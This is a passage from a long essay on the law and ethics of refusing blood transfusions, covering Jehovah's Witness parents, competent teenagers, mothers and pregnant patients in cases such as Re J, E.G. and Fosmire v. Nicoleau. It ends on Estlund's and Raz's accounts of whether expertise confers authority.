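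The change does not affect parents who refuse treatment for other reasons. Medical Brief's *New Zealand judge rules court custody for infant in anti-vax blood case* describes a four-month-old who needed heart surgery and whose parents objected only to blood from donors vaccinated against COVID-19. The judge ruled that the operation was in the baby's best interests and placed him in temporary custody. The Irish Times' *Judge orders potentially life-saving medication for girl against mother's wishes* (2026) reports that in November 2026 an Irish judge ordered epilepsy medication for a teenage girl whose mother blamed her seizures on "electromagnetic" forces. The girl's father supported the treatment.

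These parents disagree with the doctors about the facts. Medical evidence can show that a mother is wrong about what causes seizures, but it could not have shown that Rhoda Labrenz was wrong to fear for her baby's next life.

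## What happens when a teenager refuses for themselves?

Unlike a small child, a 14-year-old may understand an operation and its dangers as well as her parents do. If adults can refuse blood because they have the capacity to decide, a teenager who has that capacity should be able to refuse too. But if the law protects everyone below a certain age, her understanding won't be enough to let her refuse.

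### A capable 14-year-old in Scotland

In November 2025 a Scottish health board asked the Court of Session for permission to transfuse a 14-year-old Witness who was about to have a medical procedure. The procedure was certain to cause some blood loss but very rarely requires a transfusion. She accepted blood fractions but refused the main components of blood, even in an emergency, as her religion then required.

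The judge, Lady Tait, gave her reasons in *Petition of A Scottish Health Board* (Tait, 2025). People under 16 generally lack legal capacity in Scotland, but a child can consent to treatment if a doctor treating her thinks she can understand it and its possible consequences. Tait held that a child who can consent can also withhold consent, so the girl had to understand what might happen without blood. Her doctors were satisfied that she did.

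The girl's *curator ad litem* described her as "mature, confident and articulate" and found that she had researched her decision thoroughly. She understood why the health board had gone to court and accepted that doctors could transfuse her if the judge allowed it, but she expected them to use blood only as a last resort.

No Scottish judge had published a ruling on a child under 16 who had capacity and refused treatment. Tait borrowed a three-step test from the English Court of Appeal:

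1. Establish how likely the danger is and how bad it would be. The girl was very unlikely to need blood, but if she needed it and didn't get it, she could die or suffer brain damage.
2. Decide whether the court has to rule now. It did, because a bleeding patient probably couldn't wait for a hearing.
3. Decide what is best for the child, weighing the preservation of life against her autonomy.

On 4 December Tait authorized a transfusion at any time up to 14 days after the procedure, if the doctor in charge considered it necessary to avoid serious harm. She wrote that a child's views carry more weight as the child matures but are never "determinative".

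Tait said little about why the court should override the girl's refusal. She emphasized that the doctors respected the girl and would try everything else first, which makes the order less intrusive but doesn't explain why a capable patient should have to accept it. Nobody filed a formal objection and the curator supported the order, so Tait had no opposing argument to answer.

The Scottish lawyer Adrian Ward, writing in *Mental Capacity Report* (Ruck Keene, Butler-Cole and colleagues, 2026), complained that she did not say whether a 17-year-old or a 19-year-old would have fared differently, or on what evidence. Scots acquire full legal capacity at 16, so the same girl could presumably refuse blood two years later without understanding the decision any better. He compared her treatment with the old practice of treating adults as incapable because of a diagnosed mental disorder, whatever they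 understood. The comparison has some force, but an age limit is easier to defend than a restriction that might last for life, because everyone grows out of childhood.

### Why consent can be enough when refusal isn't

The English law on capable children comes from a dispute about contraception. Victoria Gillick wanted a guarantee that doctors would not give her five daughters contraceptive advice or treatment without her consent while they were under 16. She lost in the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, as Goold (2021) explains in *Children and Consent to Medical Treatment*. Lord Scarman held that a parent's right to decide ends when the child has enough intelligence and understanding to "understand fully what is proposed". Lawyers call such a child Gillick competent. Some American states recognize a similar rule, the mature minor doctrine, which lets a person below the age of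 majority make a medical decision if she is mature enough for it.

A girl of 13 has been able to consent to an abortion on this basis. Scarman's words seem to give her the same power to refuse treatment. But in 1992, in a case about a 16-year-old with anorexia, the English Court of Appeal held that judges may overrule a competent minor's refusal. Lord Donaldson compared consent to a flak jacket that protects a doctor from being sued. The doctor needs only one, and can get it from a competent minor, a parent or a court. If the minor refuses, a parent or a court can therefore still consent to the treatment. Nobody else can consent for her once she is a competent adult.

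This explains how the rule works but doesn't justify it. The ethicist Dominic Wilkinson points out that it seems inconsistent to find a patient capable of consenting to a treatment but not of refusing it.

One answer is that a doctor has already checked the treatment a teenager consents to. Doctors may offer only treatments that meet professional standards, so her bad choice leads to bad treatment only if the doctor has also made a mistake. Suppose doctors recommend treatments to 1,000 competent teenagers, 20 of the recommendations are wrong, and one teenager in ten chooses badly whether the recommendation is right or wrong. Two teenagers will accept a treatment they should have refused, and 98 will refuse one they should have accepted. Even if the teenagers accepted all 20 bad recommendations, bad refusals would be about five times as common.

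These invented numbers show why a court might examine refusals more closely, especially when a mistake could be fatal. But this reason holds only if someone can tell a bad choice from one the doctor merely disagrees with. That is possible when a boy refuses chemotherapy because he wrongly thinks his cancer has gone, but a Witness who accepts every medical fact hasn't made a mistake that doctors are trained to detect. The argument also applies to adults, who refuse good treatment too, so it can't by itself justify a different rule for teenagers.

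### E, F and J

Tait's three-step test came from the cases of two English Witnesses whose competence nobody disputed. E was 16 years and eight months old and needed her appendix removed. Bevan Brittan's *A predilection not a presumption* (2022) puts her chance of a serious bleed at roughly 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000. F was 17 years and five months old and had torn his spleen in a motorbike accident. His chance of a serious bleed was below 10 percent, but one would probably require surgery and blood within an hour. According to Wheeler's *Overruling the capacitous refusal of blood* (2022), his surgeon conceded that a forced transfusion might do him serious psychological harm.

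Judges authorized blood for both teenagers, but neither ended up needing it. They appealed anyway. Their lawyer argued that courts should presume in favor of a competent young person's decision, and that the dangers were too remote to justify overriding it. The Court of Appeal rejected both arguments in 2021, as 39 Essex Chambers' *E & F (Minors: Blood Transfusion)* (2021) explains. A minor's wishes count heavily, but the judge has to decide what is best for her, and even a small risk of death can justify overriding her refusal.

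The appeal judges also doubted that doctors could use their emergency powers to give a competent patient treatment that she had foreseen and refused. A surgeon who knows that a capable teenager refuses blood therefore can't rely on waiting until she is bleeding and then transfusing her without a court order.

J was 17 years and seven months old, an apprentice electrician with a blocked kidney. His surgeon had done more than 190 similar operations and couldn't recall transfusing anyone. A second surgeon thought it "extraordinarily unlikely" that J would need blood, but didn't want to stand in an operating theater watching a child die when he could prevent it.

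J traveled to London and gave evidence himself. He said that he would feel "violated" and "tormented" if he woke up to learn that he had received blood. He also knew something about death because he had supported a dying school friend. In *Re J* (Cobb, 2024), the judge called the decision "extremely finely balanced" and upheld J's refusal. He accepted that blood might save J's life, but thought J would enjoy his life much less after a transfusion. The operation went ahead on 24 April 2024, and J recovered well without blood.

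J's risk does not explain why he won and E lost, because J may have been in more danger than E. A surgeon who has needed no blood in 190 operations can't rule out a risk as high as about 1.6 percent, since at that rate 190 operations in a row without blood would still happen about one time in twenty. However, J was 11 months older than E and had a full hearing before planned surgery, while a judge decided E's case on the day the hospital applied. F's case is easier to distinguish from J's because, although F was only two months younger, his injury could have started bleeding again at any time.

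Wheeler (2024), in *Jehovah's Witnesses*, suggests that J's case may be the first of its kind in English law and might help younger competent children. In earlier cases where judges respected a refusal, the doctors had not seriously opposed it. But J, unlike an adult, still needed the judge to agree that his refusal was in his best interests.

### Illinois and Canada

The Illinois Supreme Court went further in *In re E.G.* (1989). E.G. was 17 and had leukemia, and her mother supported her refusal of blood. Doctors expected her to die within about a month without treatment. Transfusions and chemotherapy offered about an 80 percent chance of remission, though only 20 to 25 percent of such patients survived long term. A judge appointed a guardian, who consented to transfusions.

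The Illinois Supreme Court later held that a minor may refuse even life-saving treatment if there is clear and convincing evidence that she is mature enough to decide. Judges must still weigh the state's interests, including the preservation of life, and a parent's wish to have her treated would count heavily against the refusal. The ruling cleared E.G.'s mother of neglect, but by then E.G. had turned 18 and had already received the transfusions.

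In Canada, a 14-year-old known as A.C. was bleeding from the bowel when she refused blood. Psychiatrists thought she understood what refusing meant, but a judge ordered a transfusion without deciding whether she was mature enough to refuse. Human Rights Law Centre's *Supreme Court of Canada Balances the Right to Freedom of Religion* summarizes the 2009 ruling in *A.C. v. Manitoba*. The court upheld the law that had allowed the order, but held that a child's wishes must count in deciding what is best for her, and must be given more weight the more mature she is.

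Wilkinson interprets this as a sliding scale on which the wishes of a mature enough teenager prevail. He notes that some Canadian 15-year-olds have since avoided transfusions. E and F relied on the case for the same reason. Granet, in *Jehovah's Witnesses and blood transfusions for 16- and 17-year-olds*, reports that the English judges were not persuaded, because the Canadian court had kept its power to override even patients of 16 and 17.

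### Two pregnant teenagers

In August 2018 a hospital in Melbourne, Australia, asked a judge for permission to transfuse a 17-year-old Witness if she bled heavily after giving birth. Bleeding was more likely because she was small, the baby was large and it was her first, according to The New Daily's *Court tells 'naive' Jehovah's Witness she must accept transfusion* (2018). One doctor told the court that the teenager "believes naively that all will be well", the NZ Herald reported. When a psychiatrist asked about the danger to her child, she answered, "If the baby has to die, she has to die."

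The psychiatrist thought her family and community had strongly influenced her. She had broken their rules by having sex before marriage, and he could imagine she feared "further punishment". The judge, Cameron Macaulay, was not satisfied that she was mature enough to understand the consequences of refusing. He allowed blood only after all other methods had failed and two doctors had agreed, according to BioEdge's *Melbourne hospital given right to administer transfusion without consent*.

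In February 2026 Irish judge Mark Heslin made a similar order for a 16-year-old who was 37 weeks pregnant. Irish Legal News' *High Court* reports that she would accept cell salvage, but her consultant explained that it might not be available or work fast enough in a massive bleed. She did not object to her baby receiving blood. The Irish Times' *Pregnant girl (16) can be given treatment despite religious objection* (2026) reports that she had chosen not to be baptized yet and was "not strongly into her religion at the moment". She told her court-appointed guardian that it would be easier if someone else decided, although she would still feel guilty.

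Besides the danger, Heslin's two main reasons were that the girl's doctor doubted her capacity and that an order would relieve her of an oppressive burden. The doctor thought the girl's religious beliefs had "clouded" her judgment so much that she couldn't weigh the information. That is a poor test of capacity, because it would disqualify nearly every devout Witness, including Georgette Malette. The doctor's other concern, that the girl expected too much of the alternatives to blood, was a much better reason for doubt. Her wish for someone else to decide is good evidence that she wasn't simply being overruled.

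A judge can override a teenager's refusal without finding the teenager incompetent. In *Minister for Health v AS* (2004), an Australian judge authorized transfusions for a 15-year-old with lymphoma despite finding him Gillick competent, according to End of Life Law in Australia. Overriding a competent patient is harder on him in one way, but at least it doesn't present a disagreement about values as a lack of understanding.

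| Case | Age | Capable? | Danger | Outcome | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scotland, 2025 | 14 | Yes | Need for blood very unlikely | Blood authorized if needed | Her life outweighed her views |
| E, England, 2021 | 16 years 8 months | Yes | About 1 in 1,000 to 2,000 | Blood authorized if needed | A remote risk of death still mattered |
| F, England, 2021 | 17 years 5 months | Yes | Below 10% | Blood authorized if needed | A bleed could kill him quickly |
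| J, England, 2024 | 17 years 7 months | Yes | Very small | Refusal upheld | His maturity, and the harm of unwanted blood |
| E.G., Illinois, 1989 | 17 | Yes | Death expected within about a month | Transfused; right to refuse recognized later | Clear evidence of maturity |
| A.C., Canada, 2009 | 14 | Psychiatrists thought so | Already bleeding | Transfused; order upheld | Her best interests |
| Melbourne, 2018 | 17 | No | Raised, not quantified | Blood authorized as a last resort | Too immature to choose death |
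| Ireland, 2026 | 16 | Doubtful | Raised, not quantified | Blood authorized as a last resort | Her right to life, and relief from the decision |

Outside Illinois, a teenager's competence gives her wishes more weight, but a judge usually makes the decision because of her age. Judges in Scotland and England overrode capable teenagers, while J won despite J's age, so neither competence nor age alone settles these cases.

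### Can being under 18 justify the difference?

A teenager who dies can't reconsider. An unwanted transfusion can't be undone either, and the Melbourne girl's mother compared it to assault or rape. But the girl would still be alive, and she could go on practicing her religion and refuse the next transfusion.

Still, death is just as permanent for an adult, and the law lets adults refuse transfusions. It also lets competent minors consent to abortions, which are irreversible. So the permanence of death can justify overriding a teenager's refusal only if there is some further reason to protect teenagers.

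Wilkinson suggests that parents' duty to protect their children's health doesn't end as soon as a child can decide for herself. He thinks a society can reasonably grant the right to refuse life-saving treatment at the same age as other serious rights, such as voting, but accepts that this doesn't determine what the age should be. In Scotland, E could presumably have refused blood at 16, while an English court could override her until she was 18.

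A religious upbringing is a good reason to question each teenager carefully and in private, but not to override every teenager's refusal. A Witness of 30 who grew up in the religion heard the same teaching as a Witness of 15, and her refusal is binding. But a 15-year-old usually also lives with her parents and depends on them, so she has more to fear from disappointing them. A court order can protect her from blame, because she didn't choose the transfusion. This protection seems to have mattered to the Irish girl, but it didn't help J, whose views the judge found were "authentically his own".

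The fact that J was nearly 18 can be used to argue for either side. Cobb thought it was a reason for restraint, since in less than six months no court could have interfered. Someone else might say that J could accept the law's protection for a few more months. But J couldn't safely postpone the whole operation, and the age limit gave him a reason to choose worse treatment. He had offered to have only a temporary tube put in and wait until he was 18 for the rest, which his surgeons advised against because it would make the later surgery riskier.

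Granet defends an age limit of 18 because it leaves a margin for error. Some people of 16 or 17 seem mature but aren't, and the law protects them by also restricting others who are mature. This is a reasonable defense of a general rule, but less convincing once doctors and a judge have examined a particular teenager and found her capable. They could still be wrong, and even a careful interview can't show whether her convictions will last.

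### The boy who refused again

In September 1990 Alan Ward, the judge who later heard T's case, had to decide whether doctors could give transfusions to a boy of 15 years and ten months with leukemia. The usual drugs offered an 80 to 90 percent chance of full remission, but he would need transfusions. He and his parents refused them, so the doctors tried a treatment with a 60 percent chance. After two weeks his chance had fallen to 40 or 50 percent and he was in danger of a stroke or heart attack, so the hospital went to court.

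Ward visited the boy and was impressed by his intelligence, but found that he didn't understand how frightening it would be to fight for breath or how much his family would suffer as they watched. His doctor had thought it unnecessary to tell him this, and Ward didn't tell him either. Goold objects that adults don't have to understand this much, and that the boy may not have understood because people withheld the information. She is right, and Ward didn't need the finding to override the boy's refusal. In the 1992 anorexia case, Lord Justice Balcombe used Ward's decision as an example of when a court should override a minor who does understand.

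Ward also thought that the boy's faith might weaken with age. He authorized the transfusions, and the boy recovered. The leukemia returned when he was in his twenties. As an adult he could refuse blood, and he died after refusing it. Park (2018) tells the story in *The Children Act*, a review of the film based on Ian McEwan's novel about the case.

Critics of the order can say that the boy meant what he said. Ward doubted that the boy's will was "fully free", but the boy made the same choice as an adult. Supporters can answer that the order gave him several more years of life, and that he made the second decision with an adult's experience. His later refusal is good evidence against dismissing a teenager's faith as a phase. It doesn't show that Ward should have let him die at 15, because the order would have given him those years whether or not he later changed his mind.

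One case also can't show how many teenagers change their minds. A former elder who commented on Wilkinson's article was baptized as a Witness at nine and had been ready to die rather than accept blood. He stopped believing in the policy in his late thirties. His story is a reason to keep young Witnesses alive, but it doesn't support treating 18 as the age when their convictions settle.

Wilkinson was writing about X, a 15-year-old with sickle cell disease. An English judge found her competent but still ordered a transfusion. X was likely to need blood repeatedly, so one order could not end the dispute, and once she turned 18 the decision would be hers alone.

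## What justifies letting adults refuse for themselves but not for their children?

A four-year-old can't decide for himself whether to have a blood transfusion, but that doesn't explain why his parents may not refuse one for him. They choose his school, diet and religion, and they usually know and love him far more than any judge does. A justification has to explain why they may not make this particular decision for him, and why his mother may still refuse a transfusion for herself.

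### Harm to oneself and harm to others

The best-known answer comes from *On Liberty* (1859), by the English philosopher John Stuart Mill. Applied to blood, his argument has five steps:

1. The state may force a person of mature faculties to do something only to prevent harm to others. Her own good is not a sufficient reason.
2. A competent adult who refuses blood risks her own life.
3. So the state may not transfuse her by force.
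4. Parents who refuse blood for their child risk someone else's life.
5. So the state may overrule them. It may overrule the child too, because his faculties are not yet mature.

Mill thought many people resisted the fourth step. He complained that they behaved as if a man's children were literally part of him.

The second step overlooks the risk that a mother who refuses blood will die and leave young children behind. Mill thought the state could punish a man who drank until he couldn't support his family, though for failing them and not for drinking. On that reasoning, a widow with three small children may have no right to refuse blood. But American appeal judges have mostly sided with mothers who refuse, so Mill's principle does not fully explain the law.

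### The adult the child will become

In 1980 the legal philosopher Joel Feinberg proposed a different basis, which he called the child's right to an open future. The term covers rights that adults have but small children can't yet use, such as the right to choose a religion. Feinberg held that children have these rights "in trust", and that other people can violate them in advance. A two-month-old can't walk down the street, but anyone who cut off his legs would violate his right to do so later.

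For blood, the argument goes like this:

1. As an adult, the boy will have the right to choose his own religion and medical treatment.
2. Other people violate that right now if they make it impossible for him to use it later.
3. If he dies at four, he will never use it.
4. So his parents may not refuse blood that he needs to survive.

Clune-Taylor (2024), in *Arguments for a ban on pediatric intersex surgery*, also bases the restriction on the child's future autonomy, meaning the ability to live by their own values later. She compares Witness parents with parents who agree to medically unnecessary surgery on a baby whose genitals don't look typically male or female. Both groups of parents make an irreversible decision for reasons central to who they are.

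An obvious objection is that doctors override Witness parents because the child would otherwise die, whereas babies can live well without the surgery. Clune-Taylor replies that preventing harm is not the real reason doctors override the parents. She points to how people treat uncertainty in Witness cases, and to cases in which doctors must restrict the autonomy of adult patients. If she is right, the justification for transfusing children also limits parental choices that don't threaten anyone's life. Darby (2013), in *The child's right to an open future*, considers whether Feinberg's principle applies to circumcising healthy boys.

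A view based only on future autonomy has trouble explaining cases where the patient will never be able to decide. Quimbee's case summary *In re Storar* describes John Storar, a 52-year-old with bladder cancer and the understanding of an 18-month-old. His mother, who was his guardian, wanted doctors to stop giving him blood. In 1981 New York's highest court ruled that the transfusions could continue. Storar had no future autonomy to protect. Similarly, if a six-year-old had a disease that would kill her by the age of ten, a judge would surely order a transfusion that gave her those four years.

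Defenders of the future-autonomy view could say that the welfare of such patients is a separate reason to treat them. But if welfare is a good enough reason to transfuse Storar, it is also a good enough reason to transfuse the four-year-old, and the boy's future autonomy is only an additional reason.

In *The Foundation of the Child's Right to an Open Future* (2014), the philosopher Joseph Millum disputes the second step of Feinberg's argument. He argues that respecting people's autonomy means respecting what they decide now. If a man says today that a friend may borrow his pen, she has permission, even if he would refuse tomorrow. A baby has not yet made any decisions to respect. Cutting off a baby's legs would still be wrong, even if he were never going to walk, because it would injure his body.

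Millum also doubts that parents could owe a child as many options as possible. He imagines a sect that admits only people baptized as infants. A father who declines to have his daughter baptized permanently closes that option to her, but he hardly violates her rights. Claudia Mills argued in *The child's right to an open future?* (2003) that parents can't keep a child's future fully open, because any upbringing closes some options. She also argued that they shouldn't try, because a child who samples many ways of life misses what she could gain only by growing up inside one.

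A more modest right to a reasonable range of options avoids these problems, but it requires a way to decide which options matter, which Feinberg's argument can't provide. In *No right to an open future* (2025), Millum concludes that the child's interests and other uncontroversial rights can support every justified claim that people make in the name of an open future.

These criticisms are strongest when people use the open future to settle disputes about schools or music lessons. They matter less for blood transfusions, because a child has to survive to have any options. But the child's interest in staying alive already explains why he should have the transfusion, and it explains Storar's transfusions too, so it is the better basis for the rule.

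### Parents as trustees

A transfusion may be in a child's interests, but we still need to explain why his parents have no power to refuse it. John Locke gave one explanation in 1689, when he argued that parents have power over their children because they have a duty to look after them until the children can look after themselves. Later writers have compared parents to trustees. A trustee who manages an orphan's money may choose between reasonable investments, but she may not donate it to her church, however sincere her beliefs. On this view, parents may choose between reasonable treatments, but they may not give up the child's life for their own faith.

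This explanation also covers Storar, because his mother held her power as guardian for his benefit. It applies even when parents are neither selfish nor careless, just as a trustee who gave away the money out of love for the orphan's soul would still have exceeded her powers.

Parents are not much like trustees in other ways. Millum describes a mother who takes an attractive job in another city, although her son's new school offers no music lessons and one fewer foreign language. Most people would let her weigh her own interests against his, but a trustee managing an orphan's money may not do the same. Parents also share their lives with their children, and RE:Online's *Family and community* notes that Witnesses attach great importance to raising children within the faith. Mills's argument gives this some support, because if growing up inside a tradition is valuable, parents need room to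 pass theirs on.

A court order for blood leaves the parents most of their freedom to raise their son in their faith. They can take him home, bring him to services and teach him that the judge was wrong. They might answer that a faith means little if they may follow it only until it demands a serious sacrifice. That is a strong argument for letting them refuse blood for themselves. But when they refuse it for their son, he stands to lose the most, and a parent's claim to pass on a way of life can hardly extend to letting the child die for it.

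### Does the judge have to think the religion is false?

*Children of Jehovah's Witnesses and adolescent Jehovah's Witnesses*, an article on the rights of young Witnesses, describes the loss of eternal life as the punishment for accepting blood. If Rhoda Labrenz was right about her baby Cheryl's next life, the transfusion was the worst thing anyone could have done to the child. A judge who orders blood for a child's own good seems to have decided that the parents' religion is wrong, which judges are not supposed to do.

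One could reply that God would punish only people who accept blood, and that neither a baby nor her parents accept a transfusion a court has imposed. Some parents may find this comforting, but a judge can't rely on it without interpreting the religion, and Labrenz evidently believed something else.

A better reply is that the judge leaves the next life out of the decision without ruling on it. Parents who object to blood from vaccinated donors get the same answer as parents who object on religious grounds. Critics can fairly say that leaving out a loss has the same practical effect as treating it as zero. Although the judge's reasons are neutral between religions, a court order is much worse for a Witness family than for a family that has no objection to blood.

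However, a judge has no workable way to take the loss of eternal life into account. Suppose there is only a one-in-a-million chance that a transfusion would deprive the child of eternal life. If eternal life is infinitely valuable, a millionth of that loss is still infinite and outweighs any number of years on earth. The judge would then have to let parents withhold any treatment, or even food, whenever they sincerely believed that God required it. If another parent believed that God punishes children who go without blood, the judge would have an infinite loss on each side and no way to compare them.

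The most persuasive reply is that an adult's religious refusal counts because the belief behind it is her own. The judges who upheld Georgette Malette's refusal did so without deciding that her religion was true. A baby has no religious beliefs, so a judge who let the parents' belief settle the matter would be applying their religion to someone who hasn't adopted it. Witnesses themselves don't baptize infants, because they think people have to dedicate themselves to God by choice.

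Jehovah's Witnesses don't consider the rule on blood optional for children. In *Intrauterine Transfusion* (1987), a discussion in The Journal of Family Practice, the Witness representative Mike Alexander said that an unborn child has all the rights of a child already born, and that the Witnesses' position on blood also applied in the womb. He added that all aspects of child care are for the parents to decide. On this view, God's law covers even people who have never heard of it. Parents may believe that, but the state doesn't have to enforce it for them.

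This reply is weaker for older children. A seven-year-old who prays every night and is terrified of blood has religious beliefs of a kind, and a transfusion may distress him in a way it can't distress a baby. A judge should count that distress among his interests, but it weighs much less than his life. He has also probably heard only one side, from people he depends on.

The September 2026 change doesn't make the question of neutrality any easier, because judges are no better placed to rule on a private conviction than on a church's doctrine.

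### Mothers who refuse blood for themselves

In 1963 J. Skelly Wright, a federal appeals judge in Washington, treated harm to a child as a reason to override the child's mother. Jesse Jones, the 25-year-old with a ruptured ulcer, had a seven-month-old baby. Wright held a hearing at the hospital and authorized a transfusion. In his 1964 opinion in the Georgetown College case, he argued that because the state doesn't let parents abandon a child, it should not allow "this most ultimate of voluntary abandonments".

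TIME reported that none of Wright's colleagues voiced agreement with the order. One wanted it struck from the records so that nobody could cite it as a precedent, but other judges did cite it. When a New York judge let a woman refuse blood in *In re Melideo* (1976), the judge pointed out that the patient was not pregnant and had no children.

The Supreme Court of Florida took a different view of a mother's refusal in *Public Health Trust of Dade County v. Wons* (1989). Norma Wons had children of 12 and 14 and had lost more than 90 percent of her red cells to uterine bleeding. Her husband supported her refusal and said he and her relatives would care for the children. The trial judge ordered a transfusion anyway, reasoning that children have a right to two loving parents.

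Six of the seven appeal judges disagreed. Chief Justice Ehrlich wrote separately that the state's power to protect children lets it make sure that somebody looks after them, but not require that they have two parents instead of one. He added that Wons had to think about the example she set, since she could hardly teach her children to follow God's law if she broke it herself. The dissenting judge, Overton, replied that Jones's baby would also have had a father, and that Wons could have returned to a normal life after a transfusion.

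Ehrlich left open what should happen when a parent's death would leave the children with nobody to care for them. In 1993 the Supreme Court of Florida overturned a lower court's order that a separated mother of four accept treatment, because nobody had proved that her death would leave the children abandoned.

The New York Court of Appeals went further in *Fosmire v. Nicoleau* (1990). Denise Nicoleau was a practical nurse married to a radiologist. After she gave birth by cesarean, her hemoglobin fell to 4. She refused blood on religious grounds and because she feared catching AIDS. The hospital argued that her son needed both parents. Chief Judge Wachtler answered that no New York law limited the right to refuse treatment to patients without children. He noted that the state grants divorces, imprisons parents, and lets them take part in dangerous activities even though their children might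 be orphaned.

The comparison with dangerous activities is weaker than it seems, because a parachute jump is tens of thousands of times less likely to kill a parent than a hemoglobin of 4. But Wachtler's larger point still holds, because nobody could name a law that forced parents to accept medical treatment for their children's sake.

Two of the New York judges agreed with the result but thought the majority's reasoning made the right to refuse practically absolute. Judge Simons would have protected Nicoleau's refusal because it was religious, and suggested that a court might override a healthy young mother who refused for other reasons. Judge Hancock wanted courts to weigh all the circumstances, including whether the patient had dependent children.

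The two states might treat a single mother with a baby and no relatives very differently. In Florida, a judge might still override her refusal. Under Wachtler's reasoning, she could probably refuse, even though her death would badly harm her child. She may well have a moral duty to stay alive for the baby, but it doesn't follow that doctors may enforce that duty by holding her down.

### Refusals during pregnancy

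When a pregnant woman refuses a transfusion, both she and the fetus may die. In *Raleigh Fitkin-Paul Morgan Memorial Hospital v. Anderson* (1964), the New Jersey Supreme Court authorized transfusions for a Witness in late pregnancy. The judges held that the unborn child was entitled to legal protection, and that its welfare could not be separated from the mother's.

The Illinois Appellate Court reached the opposite conclusion in *In re Fetus Brown* (1997). Darlene Brown was 26 and more than 34 weeks pregnant when she lost almost 1.5 liters of blood during an operation to remove a growth. She was awake and refused blood. Her hemoglobin later fell to 3.4, and her doctor thought she and the fetus each had a 5 percent chance of surviving without a transfusion.

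On 28 June 1996 a judge made a hospital administrator the temporary custodian of the fetus, with power to consent to transfusions for Brown. According to Brown's later court filings, doctors yelled at her, held her down and sedated her while she tried to resist. She received six units of red cells and gave birth to a healthy baby on 1 July.

The appeal judges ruled that the order had been wrong. They weighed Brown's right to refuse against the state's substantial interest in the fetus and decided that her right prevailed. They rejected an earlier suggestion that transfusions are too minor to count as an invasion of the body. They also wondered how a court could enforce such an order, since the threat of a fine or prison means little to someone facing death.

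This ruling is hard to explain by harm to others, because the baby would probably have died without the order. It is just as hard to explain by future autonomy, because a fetus three days from birth has almost exactly the same future as a newborn. The judges noted that refusing blood for an infant would be neglect. If Brown's baby had needed a transfusion on 2 July, the state could have ordered one over her objection, and doctors could by then have treated the baby without putting anything into Brown.

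The Illinois judges drew partly on two abortion rulings that the US Supreme Court overruled in 2022, so judges in other states may now reach a different result. Respecting a pregnant patient's refusal can also lead to two deaths. BioEdge's *Informed consent dilemma* describes a 28-year-old Witness with leukemia who refused all blood products at a Sydney hospital. Her fetus died in the womb, and she died several days later. The staff were distressed because they believed both deaths were easily avoidable.

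### Whose body is it?

| Who refused | Whose body doctors would treat | Who else stood to lose | Ruling on appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bernice Brooks | Her own | No dependents | Refusal upheld |
| Norma Wons | Her own | Two children | Refusal upheld |
| Denise Nicoleau | Her own | Newborn son | Refusal upheld |
| Darlene Brown | Her own | Fetus and two daughters | Refusal upheld |
| Cheryl Labrenz's parents | Cheryl's | Cheryl | Transfusion upheld |
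| John Storar's mother | Storar's | Storar | Transfusion allowed |

Wons, Nicoleau, Brown and Brooks all won when they refused blood for themselves, while the people who lost were trying to refuse it for someone else. Harm to others doesn't explain these rulings, because it should have made the first three claims weaker than Brooks's.

The same distinction appears outside religious cases. In *McFall v. Shimp* (1978), a Pennsylvania judge would not force a man to donate bone marrow to his dying cousin, although the judge thought the refusal morally indefensible. The state makes parents do many things for their children, such as feeding them, sending them to school and, if a judge orders it, bringing them to the hospital for injections. American courts will also order that a child receive a stranger's blood over the mother's objection, but they do not make her give her own blood to save the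 child.

Control over one's own body isn't unlimited, since a state may require vaccination to protect the public. But in the 1905 case that upheld such laws, the man who refused had to pay five dollars and wasn't vaccinated by force. That is a much smaller intrusion than sedating a pregnant woman and transfusing her.

An adult's right to refuse blood rests on her own decision about her own body. A four-year-old can't give or refuse permission as Malette did, so somebody else has to decide whether doctors transfuse him or let him bleed. His parents might point out that his body doesn't belong to the judge either, and that he hasn't consented to the needle. That is true, but whoever decides for him, parent or judge, can only be acting on his behalf and should choose what is good for him.

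This explanation doesn't cover capable teenagers like the 14-year-old in Scotland, who had made a decision about her own body. Anyone who defends overriding her has to rely on a duty to protect young people even from their own considered choices, which is much more controversial than acting for a child who can't choose.

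## Does knowing better give anyone the right to decide?

Somebody has to decide whether a four-year-old receives blood, and his doctors know best what will happen if he doesn't. In *Democratic Authority*, the American philosopher David Estlund (2007) argues that such knowledge doesn't by itself give anyone the right to decide. He answers those who think it does with "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" and calls their inference the expert/boss fallacy.

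Estlund thinks it is sensible to take a medical expert's advice. But he writes that a doctor's right to make decisions for patients and operate on them "comes mainly from our consent, not from the doctor's expertise". The law of battery fits this claim, and Georgette Malette won her battery suit against Dr. David Shulman. Even *Epistocracy and the Anti-Authority Tenet*, which argues for giving better-informed citizens more political power, concedes that a nutritionist may not force anyone onto a diet.

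The word "mainly" is needed because doctors also treat unconscious patients and small children, who can't consent. The doctors' right to treat them must come from something else, which could still be the doctors' knowledge.

### The argument for rule by the wise

Estlund's main target is a political argument that goes back to Plato. In *Democratic Authority* he divides it into three steps:

1. There are true standards by which some political decisions are better than others.
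2. A few people know those standards better than everyone else.
3. Their knowledge justifies their having authority over everyone else.

Estlund accepts the first step, because otherwise people who campaign for fairer laws would be confused about what they were doing. He also accepts the second, because education and upbringing affect how well people judge political questions, and saying so doesn't deny that everyone deserves equal respect. He rejects the third, because knowing what should be done doesn't settle who should decide.

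In a debate on the website Cato Unbound, Estlund considered the principle that whoever really knows best may make the laws and enforce them. Whether Catholics had a right to rule would then depend only on whether they were correct. Estlund thought this implausible, and the principle is no more plausible when applied to blood transfusions. If the Governing Body of Jehovah's Witnesses really knew what God wanted, it could forbid transfusions for atheists. A doctor who claims the right to overrule a Witness because the Witness's religion is false relies on the same principle.

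Estlund himself thinks expertise can justify political authority only if a wide range of people could accept the claim to expertise, including people with mistaken opinions but not people whose outlook is crazy or vicious. The philosopher Daniel Viehoff reports in *Authority and Expertise* (2016) that critics doubt whether anyone can draw this line in a principled way. They also doubt that the test rules out every form of rule by experts, a problem Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen discusses in *Estlund on Epistocracy* (2012).

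Even a Witness who refuses blood can accept that a doctor knows more about blood loss, so the doctor's expertise would probably pass Estlund's test. But a doctor doesn't gain authority over a patient just because both accept that expertise.

### Raz: authority as a service

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz offered the best-known account of when expertise can give someone authority, the normal justification thesis, in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). The thesis holds that one person normally has authority over another if the other would act better on the reasons she already has by following that person's instructions than by relying on her own judgment.

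A pilot landing in fog, for example, has good reason to avoid other planes. She will avoid them more reliably by obeying the air traffic controller, who can see them on radar, than by guessing where they are. She also has to treat his instructions as final, because if she followed only the ones she agreed with, she would be back to guessing.

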